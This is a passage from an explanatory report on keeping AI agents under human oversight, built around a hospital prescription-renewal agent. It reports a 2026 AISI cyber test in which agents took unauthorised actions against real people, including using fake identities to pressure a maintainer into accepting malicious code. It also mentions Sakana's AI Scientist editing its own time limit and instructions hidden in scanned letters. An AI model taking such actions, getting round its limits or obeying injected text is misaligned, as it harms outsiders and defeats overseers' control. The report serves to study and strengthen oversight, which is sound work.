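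One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for people to judge, while an agent takes actions. The programming study gives some support to both sides. Participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their first results. Familiarity with the tasks may also have helped, but it seems likely that people can improve when they quickly learn what they missed, although a reviewer in ordinary work may never find out.

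Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies. The hospital group could apply them like this:

| Remedy | Example for the prescription agent |
|---|---|
| Friction at important moments | The pharmacist records a suitable dose before seeing the agent's choice |
| Better design of decisions | The agent groups related renewals, and software checks whatever needs no judgement |
| Monitoring of oversight | The hospital plants known errors and looks for falling review times |
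| Training and exercises | Pharmacists regularly renew prescriptions without the agent |
| Workload and scheduling | Pharmacists take enforced breaks and rotate between tasks |
| Role design | Nobody who reviews renewals benefits from approving more of them |

Mitchell and colleagues did not test these remedies, but call for others to do so. The experiments above support a few of them, such as giving reviewers feedback and warning them about doubtful cases, but only over short periods, so they cannot show whether a weekly session without the agent would preserve a pharmacist's skill for years. Some remedies may also be unpopular, because early evidence suggests that people dislike systems that make them rely less on AI.

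### The July 2026 cyber test

On 28 July 2026, the security team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that agents in a cybersecurity test had taken unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. The institute found 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

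In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project by using fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused to approve the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm. AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off some safety filters, so the test does not show how often agents would behave this way in ordinary use.

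The maintainer worked on an outside project, did not oversee the agent and had no stake in whether it completed its task. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this kind of separation. Reviewing other people's code was also a normal part of the maintainer's job. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. General security monitoring raised an alert three days after the unauthorised activity began on 25 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

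This was an important success for human review, but one catch is not enough to estimate how often a reviewer would stop a similar attempt. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. It is now adding tighter internet controls and live monitoring that can block actions.

### Testing the overseers

A few good catches can make weak oversight look reliable. In 2022, before agents were in wide use, Ben Green made a broader version of this argument about government algorithms. Many policies required a person to oversee an algorithm and assumed the person could do so, although the evidence suggested otherwise. Green argued that these policies gave governments a false sense of security, helped to legitimise flawed systems, and let agencies and suppliers blame the human reviewer when something went wrong. He wanted agencies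 to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight worked before they adopted it.

The hospital group could gather such evidence by planting errors among the renewals that pharmacists review. The software would have to block every planted renewal from reaching a pharmacy, even if the reviewer approved it. Suppose a pharmacist reviews 50 planted errors over several weeks and catches 35. The hit rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 81%. On a day with 20 harmful renewals, the pharmacist would catch about 11 at the low end of that interval and about 16 at the high end. With 200 planted errors and the same hit rate, the interval would narrow to about 63% to 76%.

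The errors should be spread out, because a sudden run of bad prescriptions would put the pharmacist on alert. The choice of errors matters even more. In the programming study, the share of hidden defects that people fixed ranged from 8% to 75%, depending on the task. If the test were full of obvious overdoses, the pharmacists would score very well, but the hospital would learn little about how often they catch misdated kidney tests. The hospital should therefore include faults from past incidents in the test and report results for each type of error.

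The test also has to count incorrect overrides, in which the pharmacist stops or changes a sound renewal. Otherwise, pharmacists could improve their scores just by stopping more renewals. A pharmacist may also override a harmful renewal but replace one unsuitable dose with another, so the test should record separately whether the pharmacist noticed the error, stopped it and corrected it. In the programming study, people recognised four defects on the main route but failed to fix them.

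An error caught too late can still harm the patient. If a pharmacist catches 14 harmful renewals but cancels three after the patients have taken the medicine, the review has protected only 11 people. Response time should be measured from when the error first becomes visible to when the intervention takes effect. AISI's response would look very fast measured from the security alert, but much slower measured from the first unauthorised action.

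Besides planting errors to test routine review, an organization can run drills to test what happens in an emergency. One night, the hospital group could simulate a faulty update in a copy of the system and see who notices, whether they can reach the medical director and how long the agent takes to stop. It could also rehearse a restart.

Ordinary records can provide warning signs between tests. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, or whether people stop asking for more information about risky cases. But a fast reviewer may simply be experienced. In the programming study, people who caught hidden defects spent more time without typing, so counting clicks and keystrokes would have been a poor way to find them.

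This monitoring is also a form of workplace surveillance. Managers could use it to punish staff, and pharmacists may start working towards the measure instead of the goal, for example by learning to recognise planted errors or warning one another about them. The hospital could reduce these risks by changing the errors often and responding to poor results with a break, more training or a change to the screen.

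### Why compliance is hard to test

A hospital can more easily show that it has appointed and trained an overseer than that the overseer is effective. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways to test oversight. An auditor can use a checklist, with questions such as whether there is a stop button and whether the overseer has been told about automation bias, which the EU's AI Act addresses. Or researchers can watch overseers at work and measure whether they detect errors and intervene correctly.

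Checklists are easy to use, but a hospital could complete one while its pharmacists miss most harmful renewals. The doctors in the ChatGPT trial had completed 20 hours of AI training and would probably have passed a checklist item on awareness, but wrong recommendations still lowered their scores. A longer checklist would not fully solve this, because there would always be more skills, working conditions and time limits to add.

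Direct tests give better evidence, but they require time and expertise in research on people. Their results may not carry over to another setting, because supervising a self-driving car requires long periods of attention, while supervising a hiring system may require ethical judgement. Langer and colleagues also point out that nobody has settled how often to repeat the tests, or whether a software update or a change of staff should trigger a new one. The Friday update suggests that the hospital group should at least retest whenever it changes the model.

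Some oversight duties are hard to test because they have no clear right answer. A pharmacist can plant a dangerous dose and know that the reviewer should stop it. Planting an unfair hiring decision is harder because fairness has several definitions, and a system cannot satisfy all of them at once. Psychological requirements are similarly hard to test, since an overseer may describe automation bias perfectly and still give in to it.

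Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could justify its choice after the fact. Small businesses may avoid useful AI because they cannot tell whether they comply. The researchers suggest combining the approaches, with direct tests where a checklist does not give a clear answer.

The hospital group can set its pass mark before the test, so that a poor result is harder to excuse afterwards. It might require the lower end of the interval for the hit rate to be at least 60%, and the false alarm rate on sound renewals to be at most 5%. A pharmacist who caught 35 of 50 planted errors would not yet meet that standard, because the interval starts at 56%. The hospital would then have to run a longer test, improve the review or give the agent less freedom.

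## When does another check reduce risk?

If one pharmacist misses too many harmful renewals, the obvious remedy is to add a second. Engineers call this *defence in depth*. They place several safeguards between a hazard and the people it could harm, so that if one fails, another may still prevent harm.

The psychologist James Reason pictured the safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese. Some holes are mistakes people make at the time, such as skimming past a wrong dose. Others are conditions managers or designers created long before, such as too few staff or a confusing screen. The holes open, close and move, and harm gets through when holes in every slice line up. For a prescription renewal, the slices might be the agent's escalation triggers, the hospital pharmacist, the pharmacy that dispenses the drug and a patient who notices that the tablets look different.

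Holes in several slices sometimes have a single cause, although the picture can make their alignment look like bad luck. In the Friday update, for example, one date error defeated both the escalation trigger and the pharmacist's check.

### Two checks that each miss 30%

Suppose pharmacists at the hospital group check every renewal. If a check misses 30% of errors, 6 of the day's 20 harmful renewals get through. If a second check also misses 30%, and the two are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of errors, or 1.8 renewals.

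Independence is a strong assumption. It means that an error the first pharmacist has missed is no harder than any other for the second one to spot. Reliability engineers often relax the assumption with the *beta-factor model*:

chance that both miss = *βq* + ((1 − *β*)*q*)²

*q* is the chance that one check misses an error, and *β* is the share of those misses that come from a cause affecting both checks. The first term is the chance that both checks miss an error because of a shared cause, and the second is the chance that both miss it by coincidence. With *q* = 0.3 and *β* = 0.5, 0.15 + 0.0225 = 17.25% of errors get past both checks, or about 3.5 renewals. The second pharmacist catches about 2.5 of the 6 errors that the first one missed, compared with 4.2 if the checks were independent.

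More checks of the same kind would barely help, because the shared cause alone lets through 3 harmful renewals a day, however many pharmacists it affects.

The hospital group could estimate *β* by giving the same planted errors to two pharmacists who cannot see each other's decisions. Out of 200 planted errors, about 18 would be missed by both pharmacists if their misses were independent, and about 35 if *β* were 0.5.

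A second check also adds false alarms. If either pharmacist can stop a renewal, and each independently stops 5% of sound ones, together they stop 193 of the 1,980 sound renewals, compared with 99 for one pharmacist. If both had to agree to stop a renewal, they would stop only about 5 sound ones, but more than half of the harmful renewals would go out.

### What the checks have in common

*The Importance of Diversity for Redundant Safeguards*, a note from the process-safety consultancy Primatech, explains that duplicating a safeguard reduces failures only to the extent that the copies avoid common-cause failure. In a common-cause failure, one cause defeats several safeguards at about the same time. The DC-10 airliner had three hydraulic systems so that it could still steer if it lost one. In July 1989, the tail engine of a DC-10 exploded, and the debris cut the lines of all three systems.

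Checks on an AI agent can share causes that are much less visible than an explosion:

| Shared cause | How both checks could fail | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| The same screen | It leaves out the date of the blood sample, so neither pharmacist sees it | The second pharmacist opens the original laboratory report |
| The agent's own summary | Both pharmacists read "kidney function normal", which is wrong | One pharmacist reads the record before seeing the summary |
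| The same training | Both learned an outdated dose limit | A pharmacist from the kidney clinic does the second check |
| The same underlying model | An AI monitor misreads the date just as the agent did | A simple program compares the dates |

The remedies take time, and none guarantees that the checks are independent. Two pharmacists with different screens and training may still both miss an error that is hard to see.

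### When people check together

People can also influence one another through *social loafing*, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), the psychologist Dietlind Cymek asked people to cross-check an automated system while doing other tasks. Those who worked in pairs and expected only a team evaluation made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even when Cymek combined the partners' results, the pairs did no better than one person. When people in pairs expected feedback on their individual performance, they worked about as hard as people working alone, and the pairs did better. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* describes a similar experiment, in which people who believed a crewmate was also watching missed more of the unexpected failures.

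Loafing is less of a problem in some kinds of work. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, had people search for the letter E in 320 noisy images that imitated mammograms. A tenth of the images contained one. People working alone found about 40% of the targets. Others believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair, but could not see their partner's marks. First inspectors missed about 50% of targets and second inspectors about 54%, so if their misses were independent, both would miss 27%. Both actually missed 29%, giving a combined detection rate of 71%. The partners did not actually work together, because their computers were not connected.

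In a second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks that appeared to come from a highly reliable partner. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors. In the last quarter of the test the marks stopped, and the second inspectors had to find nine targets by themselves. They found about three, roughly as many as people who had worked alone throughout. They also raised fewer false alarms.

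Other studies that Cymek reviews are less reassuring. People who checked a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors. This did not happen when the colleague was less reliable. People doing several tasks at once checked much less when they could see a reliable partner's results. A pharmacist who also answers the phone and advises doctors is more like these people than like volunteers who only look for a letter.

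A reliable machine can have the same effect. In *Lean back or lean in*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to look for defects on circuit boards. Half received boards that a robot had apparently inspected and marked, and the other half worked alone. The robot marked about 95% of the defects and missed five. Students who followed the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, while students working alone found 4.2. Both groups took their time and inspected almost the whole surface of the boards, so the students who followed the robot seem to have looked with less attention. A hospital that only recorded whether its pharmacists had opened every file would not detect this kind of inattention.

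The second check was still worth having because it found most of what the robot had missed. But if the hospital group uses pharmacists' performance alone in the formula, it will overestimate how well they do when they check after a reliable agent.

### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals have long asked two nurses to check some medicines before giving them to a patient. In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019) reviewed 13 studies and rated only three as good. Two of the three tested whether double-checking reduced errors. One observed 1,058 administrations in a Finnish hospital and found that the odds of an error were 56% lower with a double check. The other was a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses. Of the pairs that had to double-check, 33% caught a dose error, compared with 9% of the other pairs, but the study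 was too small to rule out chance and used a different drug in each group.

*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), a later study, helps to explain the weak results. Observers watched nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of them, and nurses skipped or did not complete only 6.5% of these checks. But only 36 of the checks, or 1%, were independent. In nearly all the others, one nurse told the other something that could influence the result, such as the dose they had calculated. The required checks were not clearly associated with fewer errors. When nurses double-checked without having to, the odds of an error were 29% lower, though they may have been more careful in other ways too. Each double check took 6.4 minutes on average.

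*Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports that double checks did even worse under pressure. Staff made 29 errors that a double check could still have caught, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses had checked the step that was wrong.

These findings don't justify abandoning second checks. In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices accepts that good studies are scarce but still wants hospitals to use independent checks judiciously. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, found that interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and a lack of available second nurses hinder double-checking. They recommend that hospitals define what counts as an independent check, require it mainly in higher-risk situations and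 provide enough staff to do it.

The hospital group could apply that advice to the 100 renewals that the agent escalates each day. The first pharmacist catches about 8 of the 12 harmful ones. A second pharmacist could spend 5 hours reviewing the same 100 cases without seeing the first one's decisions, knowing that they would get individual feedback on planted errors. This would catch another 2.5 harmful renewals if the checks were independent, or 1.5 with a *β* of 0.5. Each extra error caught would take between 2 and 3.5 hours, far less than the 17 hours needed to find each error among the 1,900 renewals that the agent does not escalate.

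Someone also has to decide what happens when the pharmacists disagree. Koyama and colleagues note that junior nurses may not correct a senior colleague. To avoid this, the hospital could hold the renewal until a third person has looked at it without knowing who made which decision.

### How more safeguards can make things worse

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many US experts wanted more guards at nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan gave three reasons why more guards could make the facilities less secure.

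First, each addition can create a new way for the whole system to fail. A plane with four engines is less likely to lose all its power than one with two, but more likely to have an engine catch fire. Every new guard could be an insider working for the attackers. In the hospital, an AI monitor that can edit prescriptions could make harmful changes itself.

The second is *social shirking*, Sagan's term for the loafing described above. In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), the design researcher Don Norman connects it with the crash that year of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, apparently caused by upside-down switches. More than 100 people had taken part in reviews of the craft. Norman suspects that having so many reviewers helped the problem go unnoticed, but the only evidence he offers is their number.

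The third is *overcompensation*, in which people take greater risks because they feel protected. The medical director might let the agent handle riskier drugs because two pharmacists now check every renewal. With a *β* of 0.5, the second pharmacist cuts the harmful renewals that get through from 6 a day to about 3.5. If the new drugs double the agent's errors, the number rises to about 7, and patients are worse off than they were with one pharmacist.

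How much shirking matters depends heavily on the assumptions. Sagan illustrated it with guards who each start out 75% effective and lose 15 percentage points for every colleague who joins them. At six guards, their effectiveness reaches zero. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that a proportional loss is more plausible, with each new guard reducing the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level. The same two assumptions give very different results for pharmacists who each catch 70% of errors when alone:

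| Pharmacists checking each renewal | Independent | Half of misses shared | Each loses 15 points per colleague | Each loses 15% per colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3.1 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 6.3 | 2.1 |

The figures are how many of the 20 harmful renewals get through each day. Under Sagan's assumption, adding a third pharmacist lets slightly more through, and four pharmacists let more through than one does. Under Bunn's assumption, each added pharmacist, up to the fourth, reduces the number a little.

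Bunn pointed out that nobody had published data on how strong these effects are, and that adding guards can also make each one more effective. A larger force can require two people to be present for critical tasks, and guards who believe they can win are more likely to stay and fight. He wanted facilities to learn from exercises with mock attackers. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan tested Sagan's ideas in a computer simulation. New ways to fail made security worse, and shirking added to the damage, but overcompensation did not cause a decline by itself. The simulation was built mostly on Sagan's hypotheses, so it shows that his argument is coherent but not that real guards behave this way.

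### AI monitors as a layer

An AI monitor doesn't get tired or leave the work to a colleague. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, the monitor missed 11% and the paid testers missed 86.4%. If their misses were independent, using both would let through 9.5%, which is a large improvement on such inattentive reviewers alone but a very small one on the monitor alone.

Several AI models can also check one another. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for healthcare, based on how nurses, doctors and specialists refer cases upwards. One model decides which kinds of expertise a case needs, and another assigns agents with that expertise to tiers. Up to three agents in the first tier screen for obvious risks, up to two in the second give a specialist review, and one in the third handles the most complex or critical cases.

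Each agent gives a risk level, a confidence score and its reasoning, and recommends whether to escalate the case. A case is ready to move up if any agent in the tier, or the tier as a whole, recommends it. The next tier can accept the case or send it back with feedback. A final agent reads all the opinions and writes the decision. The system can also request human review, and it often did so when its agents were very confident but rated the risk high or critical.

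Kim and colleagues tested the system on five benchmarks, covering medical ethics, risky medical requests, knowledge of health and safety, triage decisions and misleading images. They report that it beat the alternatives on four of the five, by up to 8.2%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it scored 62.0% on triage, compared with 57.1% for the next best method and 53.2% for the model alone. Some other gains were smaller than the variation between runs. The ethics result is hard to interpret because the paper defines a lower score as safer but presents the highest score as the best.

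Performance fell most when the researchers removed the first tier. Putting the strongest model there worked almost as well as using it everywhere, while putting weaker models first made the system less safe. If the hospital group uses a cheap model for screening and saves the expensive one for difficult cases, the expensive model cannot correct errors in cases it never receives.

Six doctors also assessed the system on 20 triage cases. Adding expert feedback raised its accuracy from 40% to 60%, a difference of four cases. The doctors agreed moderately well about when human oversight was necessary, poorly about whether the system's recommendations were appropriate, and not at all about how confident they were in its safety. The study supports keeping doctors involved, but it is too small to show how much they would add in a hospital. The benchmarks mostly test answers to written cases, so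 they provide little evidence of how well the tiers would supervise an agent that is changing records.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their agents may make correlated errors, especially if they use the same model. Giving one copy of a model the role of a nurse and another the role of a cardiologist changes their instructions but not what they learned in training. In the same experiments, a majority vote among five agents scored 85.2% on the health and safety questions, while a single model scored 90.8%.

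Models from different companies may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares hundreds of models and finds that they often choose the same wrong answer. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. If a question has three wrong options, two wrong answers would match by chance about a third of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so replacing two monitors with more accurate ones could reduce the number of misses but increase the share that both monitors make.

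*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) shows how shared errors can weaken majority voting. When models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote could not identify which one.

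A monitoring system could send a renewal to a pharmacist whenever any model objects, rather than following the majority, so that a lone correct answer is not outvoted. With 15 models, however, someone would have to review many lone objections that turn out to be wrong. Both studies also used exam-style questions or similar tasks, so they do not measure how often two monitors would miss the same harmful action. The hospital group would have to measure that with planted errors, just as it would for two pharmacists. It could also add a check that does not use a language model, such as a program that blocks any dose above a fixed limit.

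### How much credit a person gets

Engineers in chemical plants have to decide how much to count on a human operator for protection. In *layer of protection analysis*, they estimate how often something will go wrong and multiply that by the chance that each independent safeguard fails when needed. Suppose a tank's cooling system fails once every ten years. If the operator fails to respond to the alarm one time in ten, and a relief valve fails one time in 100, the tank will burst about once in 10,000 years.

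Engineers usually assume that a person responding to an alarm will fail at least one time in ten, so the response can reduce the estimated risk by a factor of ten at most. To claim that reduction, the plant normally needs a clear alarm, a specific action for the operator to take, training in that action and enough time to complete it. The alarm and the response must also be independent of whatever caused the problem and of every other safeguard in the calculation. An operator's response does not count if that operator's mistake caused the problem. Two people who answer the same alarm usually count as one safeguard, because a broken sensor would leave both without a warning.

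By this standard, a pharmacist who misses 30% of harmful renewals reduces the risk by a factor of only about three. Routine review is also harder than responding to an alarm, because the pharmacist gets no signal showing which renewal is wrong.

The alarm for unusually few escalations is a better candidate for the full credit. When it sounds, the on-call pharmacist could pause the agent, which takes a minute and requires no diagnosis. A separate program would have to count the escalations, because a count from the agent could fail along with the agent. The hospital group would also need to test the alarm at night and at weekends. If faulty updates that shrink the queue arrived once a year, and the alarm and the pharmacist together failed one time in ten, the agent would keep running after such an update about once in ten years. The group could claim no credit for updates that caused errors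 without changing the number of escalations, because they would not trigger the alarm.

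## How does human oversight work with other safeguards?

Preventing errors is usually better than adding checks to catch them. Article 9(5) of the EU's AI Act, as published in the European Commission's *Article 9*, applies this principle to high-risk systems. Providers must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. They must then add measures, where appropriate, to control the risks they cannot eliminate, and finally give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The residual risk must be acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole.

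*AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft European standard from CEN-CENELEC (prEN 18228), has a clause called "Hierarchy of risk control" and others on residual risk. It refers to a companion draft for logging and human oversight. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify what level is acceptable.

The date error in the Friday update shows how the three steps differ. A design solution would be a small program that reads the date of the blood sample, so the agent doesn't have to work it out. A control measure would be an approval gate for every drug that the kidneys clear. Information would be a line in the manual telling pharmacists to look out for old tests. If the builder skips the first two steps and only adds the line to the manual, pharmacists have to check dates that a program could have read.

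### Why oversight comes after design

Human oversight belongs mainly to the second step, although the overseer's screen is part of the design and the overseer's training belongs to the third. Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a way to reduce risks that technical safeguards cannot eliminate. They place it within a larger system of risk management because it cannot address every risk. A program can compare two dates 2,000 times a day without becoming less accurate, so a pharmacist's time is better spent on questions that nobody can reduce to a rule, such as whether a frail patient should stay on a drug whose dose is within normal limits.

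Combining better design with the pharmacist's review also protects more patients than the review alone. At present, the pharmacist catches about 8 of the 12 harmful renewals that the agent escalates each day, and about 12 of the day's 20 harmful renewals reach patients. Suppose a fixed dose limit prevents half of the 20, including half of the 12 escalated. The pharmacist then catches about 4 of the 6 still escalated, and the number reaching patients falls to about 6 a day. The remaining errors may be harder to spot, because the limit has removed the obvious overdoses. If the catch rate falls from 70% to 50%, about 7 a day reach patients. That is still a large improvement, but the hospital group would have to measure the catch rate again.

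Critics could object that the idea of residual risk excuses weak design. A builder might label any fault that is expensive to fix "residual" and list review by a qualified pharmacist as the safeguard, which would put the pharmacist in a moral crumple zone. The law leaves some room for this. An earlier version of Article 9 would have required providers to reduce risks as far as possible, but the final version requires only what is technically feasible and leaves the acceptable level of risk to judgement. *Regulating AI Agents* identifies another gap. Providers must design for oversight and can specify measures for deployers to take, but the Act does not clearly oblige deployers to take them, so a builder could rely on a check that no hospital carries out.

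The objection is a good reason to check how a builder applies the order, but the order itself puts design first. The hospital group could ask the builder how much harm each hazard would cause if nobody were watching. It could also ask which design changes the builder considered and rejected, because a risk is not residual if a simple program would have prevented the harm.

### Safeguards that leave less to watch

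Several technical safeguards reduce what an overseer has to watch for. The hospital group could use six of them:

| Safeguard | For the prescription agent | What it spares the pharmacist | What it cannot catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | It can renew drugs on an approved list, at the existing dose | Looking for opioids or altered doses | An approved drug that no longer suits the patient |
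| Isolation | It can reach patient records, laboratory results and the prescribing system, but not email or the web | Looking for leaked data or messages to outsiders | Harm done through the prescribing system |
| Rate and spending limits | It can send at most 250 renewals an hour, up to a daily cost | Having to react within seconds if it runs out of control | Errors at normal speed, such as the usual 20 a day |
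| Staged release | A new version starts in one clinic | Dealing with a new fault in every hospital at once | A fault that no patient in that clinic triggers |
| Action log | It records each request, the data behind it and the result | Reconstructing events from memory | Anything, until a person or program reads it |
| Agent identity | Each agent has its own account | Working out who or what acted | A harmful action from the correct account |

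*Least privilege* means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. It works best when something other than the language model enforces the limit. To enforce the ban on opioids, for example, the prescribing system can reject every opioid order from the agent's account, whatever the model writes. If the ban is only an instruction to the model, the model may misread it, or a sentence hidden in a scanned letter may cause the model to ignore it. Nannini and colleagues list this kind of external limit among the cybersecurity challenges specific to agents. Sakana's AI Scientist lacked this separation because it could edit the code that contained its time limit.

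Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Nannini and colleagues describe a "rule of 2" that the Spanish data protection authority adopted in February 2026, based on earlier work by Simon Willison and Meta. Under this rule, an agent needs human oversight if it processes untrusted input, has access to sensitive data, and takes autonomous action that affects people. An agent that does all three could read an attacker's hidden instructions and carry them out with powers the attacker lacks.

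The prescription agent has all three if it reads letters from outside clinics. The hospital group could have a separate program extract the drug names and doses from each letter and pass on only those. That would block most hidden instructions, though a forged dose could still get through. The rule also doesn't help with an honest mistake in a genuine record.

Isolation limits which systems an agent can reach. A closed network could have prevented the unauthorised actions in AISI's cyber test. But isolation would not stop any of the 20 harmful renewals, because they all go through the system the agent is supposed to use.

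Logs are most useful when they cover the oversight as well as the agent. Nannini and colleagues recommend recording each proposed action, the notice sent to the responsible person, that person's decision and reasons, and the outcome. They also recommend saving dated copies of the agent's tools, memory and rules, because otherwise nobody can distinguish a lasting change in its behaviour from ordinary variation. For example, if escalations fell from 100 a day to 85 over a month, the systemic team could run the same set of past cases through last month's copy and the current one. If the current copy escalates fewer of them, the agent has changed, but if both escalate the same number, the drop probably reflects a change in the patients.

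Giving each agent its own identity makes the log easier to interpret and lets staff block one agent without affecting other users. If the agent used a pharmacist's login, the log would show the pharmacist sending 2,000 renewals a day, and blocking the agent would also lock out the pharmacist. If several agents shared one account, staff might have to stop them all to stop one.

Safeguards can also interfere with each other. Strict isolation might prevent the agent from seeing a manufacturer's drug recall notice, and a rate limit might delay urgent renewals after a public holiday. Article 9(4) therefore requires providers to consider how their measures interact.

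### Four ways to intervene

When other safeguards fail, the overseer needs a way to step in. Under Article 14(4) of the AI Act, providers must enable overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to disregard, override or reverse a system's output, and to stop the system in a safe state. The overseer's choice among these options depends largely on how far the agent's action has gone.

Suppose the prescription agent drafts a renewal for a patient with weak kidneys. Before the agent sends it, the pharmacist can *disregard* the draft and leave the decision to the patient's doctor, or *override* it with a lower dose if the doctor agrees. After the agent sends the renewal, the pharmacist has to *reverse* it by cancelling the order and making sure the pharmacy has seen the cancellation. Once the patient has taken the tablets, nobody can reverse the dose, and the pharmacist can only limit the damage,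 perhaps by arranging an urgent blood test. If the same error keeps appearing, the pharmacist can stop the agent and move the whole service to a *safe state*.

A sudden stop can cause harm. The agent writes each renewal into the patient's record and then sends it to a pharmacy. If the pharmacist cuts the power between those two steps, the record shows a renewal that no pharmacy has received. A doctor who reads the record assumes the patient has a new supply and does nothing, while the patient runs out of medicine. If the agent later restarts and repeats the whole task, another patient may receive two supplies.

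Software can reduce this danger by making the agent either finish both steps or undo the first. It can also give every renewal a unique number, which lets the pharmacy reject duplicates. A good stop function would block new renewals immediately, settle the unfinished ones and give the pharmacists a list of any it could not settle.

Even then, the service is safe for only a limited time. If 5% of patients have less than two days' medicine left when their renewal is due, a two-day stop leaves 100 people from the first day's batch without medicine. One pharmacist could renew their prescriptions by hand in a day if someone had sorted the requests by urgency. For a longer stop, the hospital group would need more staff or an emergency supply.

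### The limits of stop buttons and rollback

*Regulating AI Agents* gives different reasons for doubting emergency stops and rollbacks. A kill switch shuts a system down when certain events occur, so someone has to specify those events in advance, which is often impossible when an agent acts independently in new situations. A rollback needs a clearly defined safe state to return to, and there may be none after an irreversible action. The paper criticises Article 14(4) for assuming that people can understand an agent's behaviour in real time and that stopping or reversing it is technically feasible.

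The point about kill switches applies mostly to automatic triggers. A pharmacist can press a stop button for a reason nobody listed in advance, if they notice something is wrong. The prescription agent also does a narrow job, so dangerous events are easier to list than for a general-purpose assistant.

Rolling back to last night's patient records would remove the agent's mistakes, but it would also delete notes that doctors have written since, and it would not recover tablets already dispensed. The hospital group needs a separate remedy for each type of action and should know before launch which actions have none. Baum and colleagues point out that Article 14 requires effective oversight even for agents that are difficult to correct while they work. This strengthens their case for setting limits in advance, especially on actions that nobody can undo.

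### Knight Capital: when people react too slowly

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, sent millions of unwanted orders to the market in about 45 minutes and ultimately lost more than $460 million. Its software followed fixed rules and was not an AI agent, but it acted much faster than the people supervising it. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US stock market regulator.

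Knight had installed new code for routing orders in stages, starting on 27 July. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. That server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the signal meant to activate the new code activated this old function. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that stopped the function when an order was complete, without testing the function again. So when customers' orders reached the eighth server, it kept buying and selling. It made more than 4 million trades from 212 orders, and Knight lost about $10 million for each minute of trading.

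Knight had versions of several safeguards, but none of them stopped the orders:

- The staged release did not reveal the fault, because the orders that triggered it only began to arrive on 1 August.
- From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.
- The account that collected the unexplained trades had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders.
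- Senior staff saw the positions growing. The account mixed trades from several sources, however, so they could not quickly tell where these came from.

The positions eventually reached about $6.65 billion. If they had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed the $2 million limit in less than a second, too fast for a person to react but not for an automatic block.

While the system was still trading, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly, but this made it worse by activating the old function there too. Knight had no procedure for them to follow, and the SEC concluded that staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings, according to the SEC.

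The case suggests that when damage can grow faster than people can react, an automatic limit should stop the system first, and people should look for the cause afterwards. Such a limit also partly answers the objection to kill switches, because people at Knight could decide that $2 million of unexplained trades was too much without foreseeing a forgotten function on an eighth server.

The prescription agent is slow enough that the hospital group could instead hold each renewal for longer than staff need to react. Suppose the agent handles 200 renewals an hour, a faulty update makes one in ten harmful, and staff take three hours to notice and stop it. A one-hour hold would let 400 renewals leave the hospital, 40 of them harmful, while a three-hour hold would let staff cancel every renewal made since the update. The hospital group could set the length of the hold by running drills, including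 at weekends, to measure how quickly staff react. Urgent prescriptions could not wait that long and would need a pharmacist's approval instead.

### Überlingen: when two safeguards disagree

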